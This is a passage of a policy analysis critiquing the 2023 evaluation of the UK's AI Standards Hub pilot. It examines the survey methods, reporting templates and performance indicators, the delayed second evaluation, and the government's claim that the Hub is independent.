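The department told Taylor and colleagues that the partners had engaged with this process positively and efficiently, but one partner found the reporting templates too generic in some parts and too detailed in others. The two that had sent estimates of their spending blamed short deadlines. The partners' accounting procedures also did not seem to fit the government's requirements well. For example, a company that takes two weeks to close its accounts each month cannot report its actual spending three days after the month ends.

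BSI and NPL had no direct contact with the department about monitoring. If the template required a figure that NPL's accounts did not include, NPL had to raise the problem through the Turing. This arrangement saved the department from dealing with three organisations separately, but probably made a bad template slower to fix. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the department and all three partners design and test the templates together, talk to each other directly about monitoring, and improve their financial forecasts.

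The evaluators also recommended better key performance indicators, the figures an organisation uses to track its progress. They wanted new indicators for research and for engagement in Britain and abroad, and targets for all of them, with the pilot's results as the starting point. The Hub had 869 user accounts by April 2023, but the evaluation gives no target to compare that figure with.

The partners were interested in measuring something closer to the Hub's purpose, such as the percentage increase in British participation in standards development. This would be more useful than counting accounts, but harder, because it would require knowing how many British people took part before the Hub opened and how much of any increase was due to the Hub.

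The one interviewee who asked for structured oversight wanted it to inform strategic decisions and measure the Hub's success. Taylor and colleagues listed it among possible improvements but left it out of their five main recommendations and did not describe what it would look like. One option would be a board with the right to see the partners' spending, led by an independent chair and including members from a small firm, a charity and a regulator.

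### How Oxford Information Labs evaluated the pilot

Oxford Information Labs, the consultancy where Taylor and colleagues worked, based its July 2023 report on a survey of the Hub's users, 16 interviews with users, a questionnaire for the partners and the department, and documents that included the monitoring reports.

The evaluators ran only the questionnaire themselves. The department, which had commissioned the evaluation, carried out the survey and the interviews. The Turing supplied case studies and the results of focus groups it had held with users. All the evidence from users therefore came through organisations whose work was under review.

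This matters most for the interviews, because a charity that hopes for government support may not want to tell officials that their project is poor. Five of the 16 interviewees asked to remain anonymous. The survey was anonymous from the start, but only 29 of the 869 account holders (3.3%) answered it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that users who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

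The wording and scoring of the survey also favoured the Hub. Most questions about the Hub's effects asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 10, with a positive statement, such as that the Hub "is helping" the UK AI community. The evaluators counted scores of 1 to 4 as negative, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as positive, and called everyone in the positive group a "promoter". The net promoter score that many companies use counts only people who answer 9 or 10 as promoters.

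The evaluation gives these results as percentages. Converted into people, they look like this:

| Survey question | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Hub's resources meet your expectations? | 17 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Is the Hub helping the UK AI community influence and engage with standards? | 17 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Is it helping the community have an international voice? (first result) | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
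| Is it helping the community have an international voice? (second result) | 14 | 6 | 5 | 25 |

The 68% in the second row is 17 of 25 people. If one of the 17 had given a 5 instead of a 6, it would have been 64%. If the 25 had been a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval would be about 48% to 83%, and the real uncertainty is greater because they were not.

Taylor and colleagues quote the same statement about international voice twice, word for word, and report 67% agreement the first time and 56% the second. This looks like an editing mistake. The survey had three statements about an international voice, covering standards development, market behaviour and policy decisions, so one of the figures probably belongs to another statement.

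Another prominent finding is that 82.4% of respondents considered the Hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. No more than 29 people answered the survey, so this figure must represent 14 out of 17, and 12 people probably skipped the question.

Taylor and colleagues warn readers to treat the percentages with caution. The web summary that DSIT published with the report on 19 October 2023 omits this warning. It cites "nearly 70%", 82.4% and 67% without the number of respondents, and refers to the Hub's "great impact" so far.

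### What the favourable verdict can support

Taylor and colleagues concluded that the partners had delivered "an extremely successful pilot". Their evidence shows that the partners did a lot in six months. They produced a website, a database, training modules and events, and people used them. Some users also told interviewers why they found the Hub valuable. One said that training let people contribute to standards work beyond "just turning up and casting a vote".

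The Hub's impact is much harder to determine. According to the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, an impact evaluation aims to establish whether, how far, how and why a project led to its intended results. Taylor and colleagues had no comparison group and no figures for British participation in standards work before and after the launch. Most interviewees said they could not judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards.

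Six months was too short for much of this, and the evaluators did not expect the Hub to have met its long-term goals. They treated any step towards those goals as positive, which is understandable for such a new project but made an unfavourable verdict unlikely.

Government mentions of the Hub are weak evidence that it influenced policy. Taylor and colleagues point out that the white paper on AI regulation and the Science and Technology Framework both mention it, but DSIT produced both documents, so the mentions only show that the department approved of its own project.

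The findings on governance rest mostly on the monitoring reports and the partners' accounts of themselves, because the survey and interviews barely covered how the Hub was run. All three partners wanted the department to keep contributing money, so they had a reason to praise it and to present themselves as a good team. Their complaints about templates, deadlines and planning are probably more reliable, since they had little to gain by complaining.

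### The second evaluation

On 14 August 2025, the consultancy Europe Economics won a £49,860 contract to evaluate the second period, April 2023 to March 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The work was to run from 26 August 2025 to 27 February 2026. As a new evaluator, Europe Economics had no earlier findings of its own to defend, but it started almost five months after the period ended, so some users would have had to recall events from more than two years before.

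The evaluation included a 15-minute survey about engagement with standards, awareness, training and collaboration. The invitation on the DSIT survey page asked people to give their "best estimate" if unsure of an answer. It also introduced the Hub in terms that were not neutral, as "a vital policy deliverable".

There was still no sign of a published report in early December 2026, more than nine months after the contract was due to end, although the government's Evaluation Registry may have an entry for it. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* requires ministerial departments to list their evaluations there and publish the findings by default. Its *Evaluation Registry FAQs* require publication within 12 weeks of a department agreeing the final version.

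If Europe Economics finished on the last day of its contract and DSIT approved the report at once, the publication deadline was 22 May 2026. But the date of approval is not public, so it is unclear whether the report is late. The rules also allow exemptions, including for commercial interests and for policy still being formed, and the break-up of DSIT in July may have caused a delay. Even so, DSIT (2025) promised "timely publication" in its evaluation strategy, and the first evaluation came out about 15 weeks after the date on its cover.

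In the same strategy, DSIT expects to spend about 1% to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it, though this is only a guide. If the £49,860 was the whole evaluation budget, the Hub cost very roughly £500,000 to £5 million over the two years. Under the strategy, only programmes above £40 million must have an evaluation steering group, which brings in outside challenge, so the Hub almost certainly did not need one.

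### Whether the Hub is independent of government

DSIT told the first evaluators that it valued the Hub's "independence from government", reliance on experts and openness to different groups. The claim of independence is odd, because the government helped to form the Hub, paid for it, steered it and received its reports. Taylor and colleagues write that the Hub was created under the "direction and supervision" of DCMS. In its web summary of their report, DSIT wrote that "the UK government launched" the Hub.

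The claim makes more sense if independence in expert content is separated from independence in money and agenda. Suppose ministers want a permissive standard for facial recognition and a charity wants strict limits on error rates. Independence in content means the Hub's experts can agree with the charity at a workshop on the subject. Independence in money and agenda means the Hub can choose to hold that workshop even if ministers would prefer it to work on something else.

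There is a reasonable case that the Hub is independent in content. The partners supplied the expertise, and there is no public record of the department having a right to approve or block what they published. The government has separately promised to respect BSI's independence. Officials who dislike a Hub workshop's conclusion cannot make their own view a standard, because standards require consensus in a committee outside the Hub.

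No known rule protects the Hub's content from government interference, and Taylor and colleagues give no example of the Hub publishing something the department disliked. Researchers whose project has only a few months of funding left may avoid criticising the funder without being asked to. A published Hub report that disagreed with government policy would be better evidence of independence than the department's assurance.

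The case that the Hub is independent of government in its funding and agenda is weak. The department was the only known cash funder of the pilot, and the partners credited it with informing their strategy and priorities. The Hub's stated aim, repeated in the 2025 contract notice, was to grow the UK's influence on AI standards, which is a government objective. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK government's strategy for digital standards up to 2030, includes the Hub in its action plan as a way to help people overcome barriers to taking part in standards bodies.

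Public money does not always bring control, since universities take government research grants and still choose much of what they study. The partners also had some say over the agenda, and consulted more than 100 people and organisations before settling on a programme about trustworthy AI. Taylor and colleagues found differing views on how far users, partners or the government should set priorities, and left the partners to decide. The department's claim fairly describes who supplied the expertise, but not who paid or who set the direction.

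Greater independence would also create an accountability problem. The reports to the department are the only documented regular outside check on the Hub. If the department stopped paying, as it wanted to be able to do, it would have less reason to ask for reports, and each partner might answer only to its own board. If the department instead became a formal partner, it would be checking work it was partly responsible for. Publishing the monitoring reports and setting up an oversight board with outside members would help in either case.

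The government has promised to report publicly each year on its digital standards strategy. Those reports could include the Hub, but they would be the government's account of its own policy. The strategy does not commit the government to publishing separate results or spending figures for the Hub.
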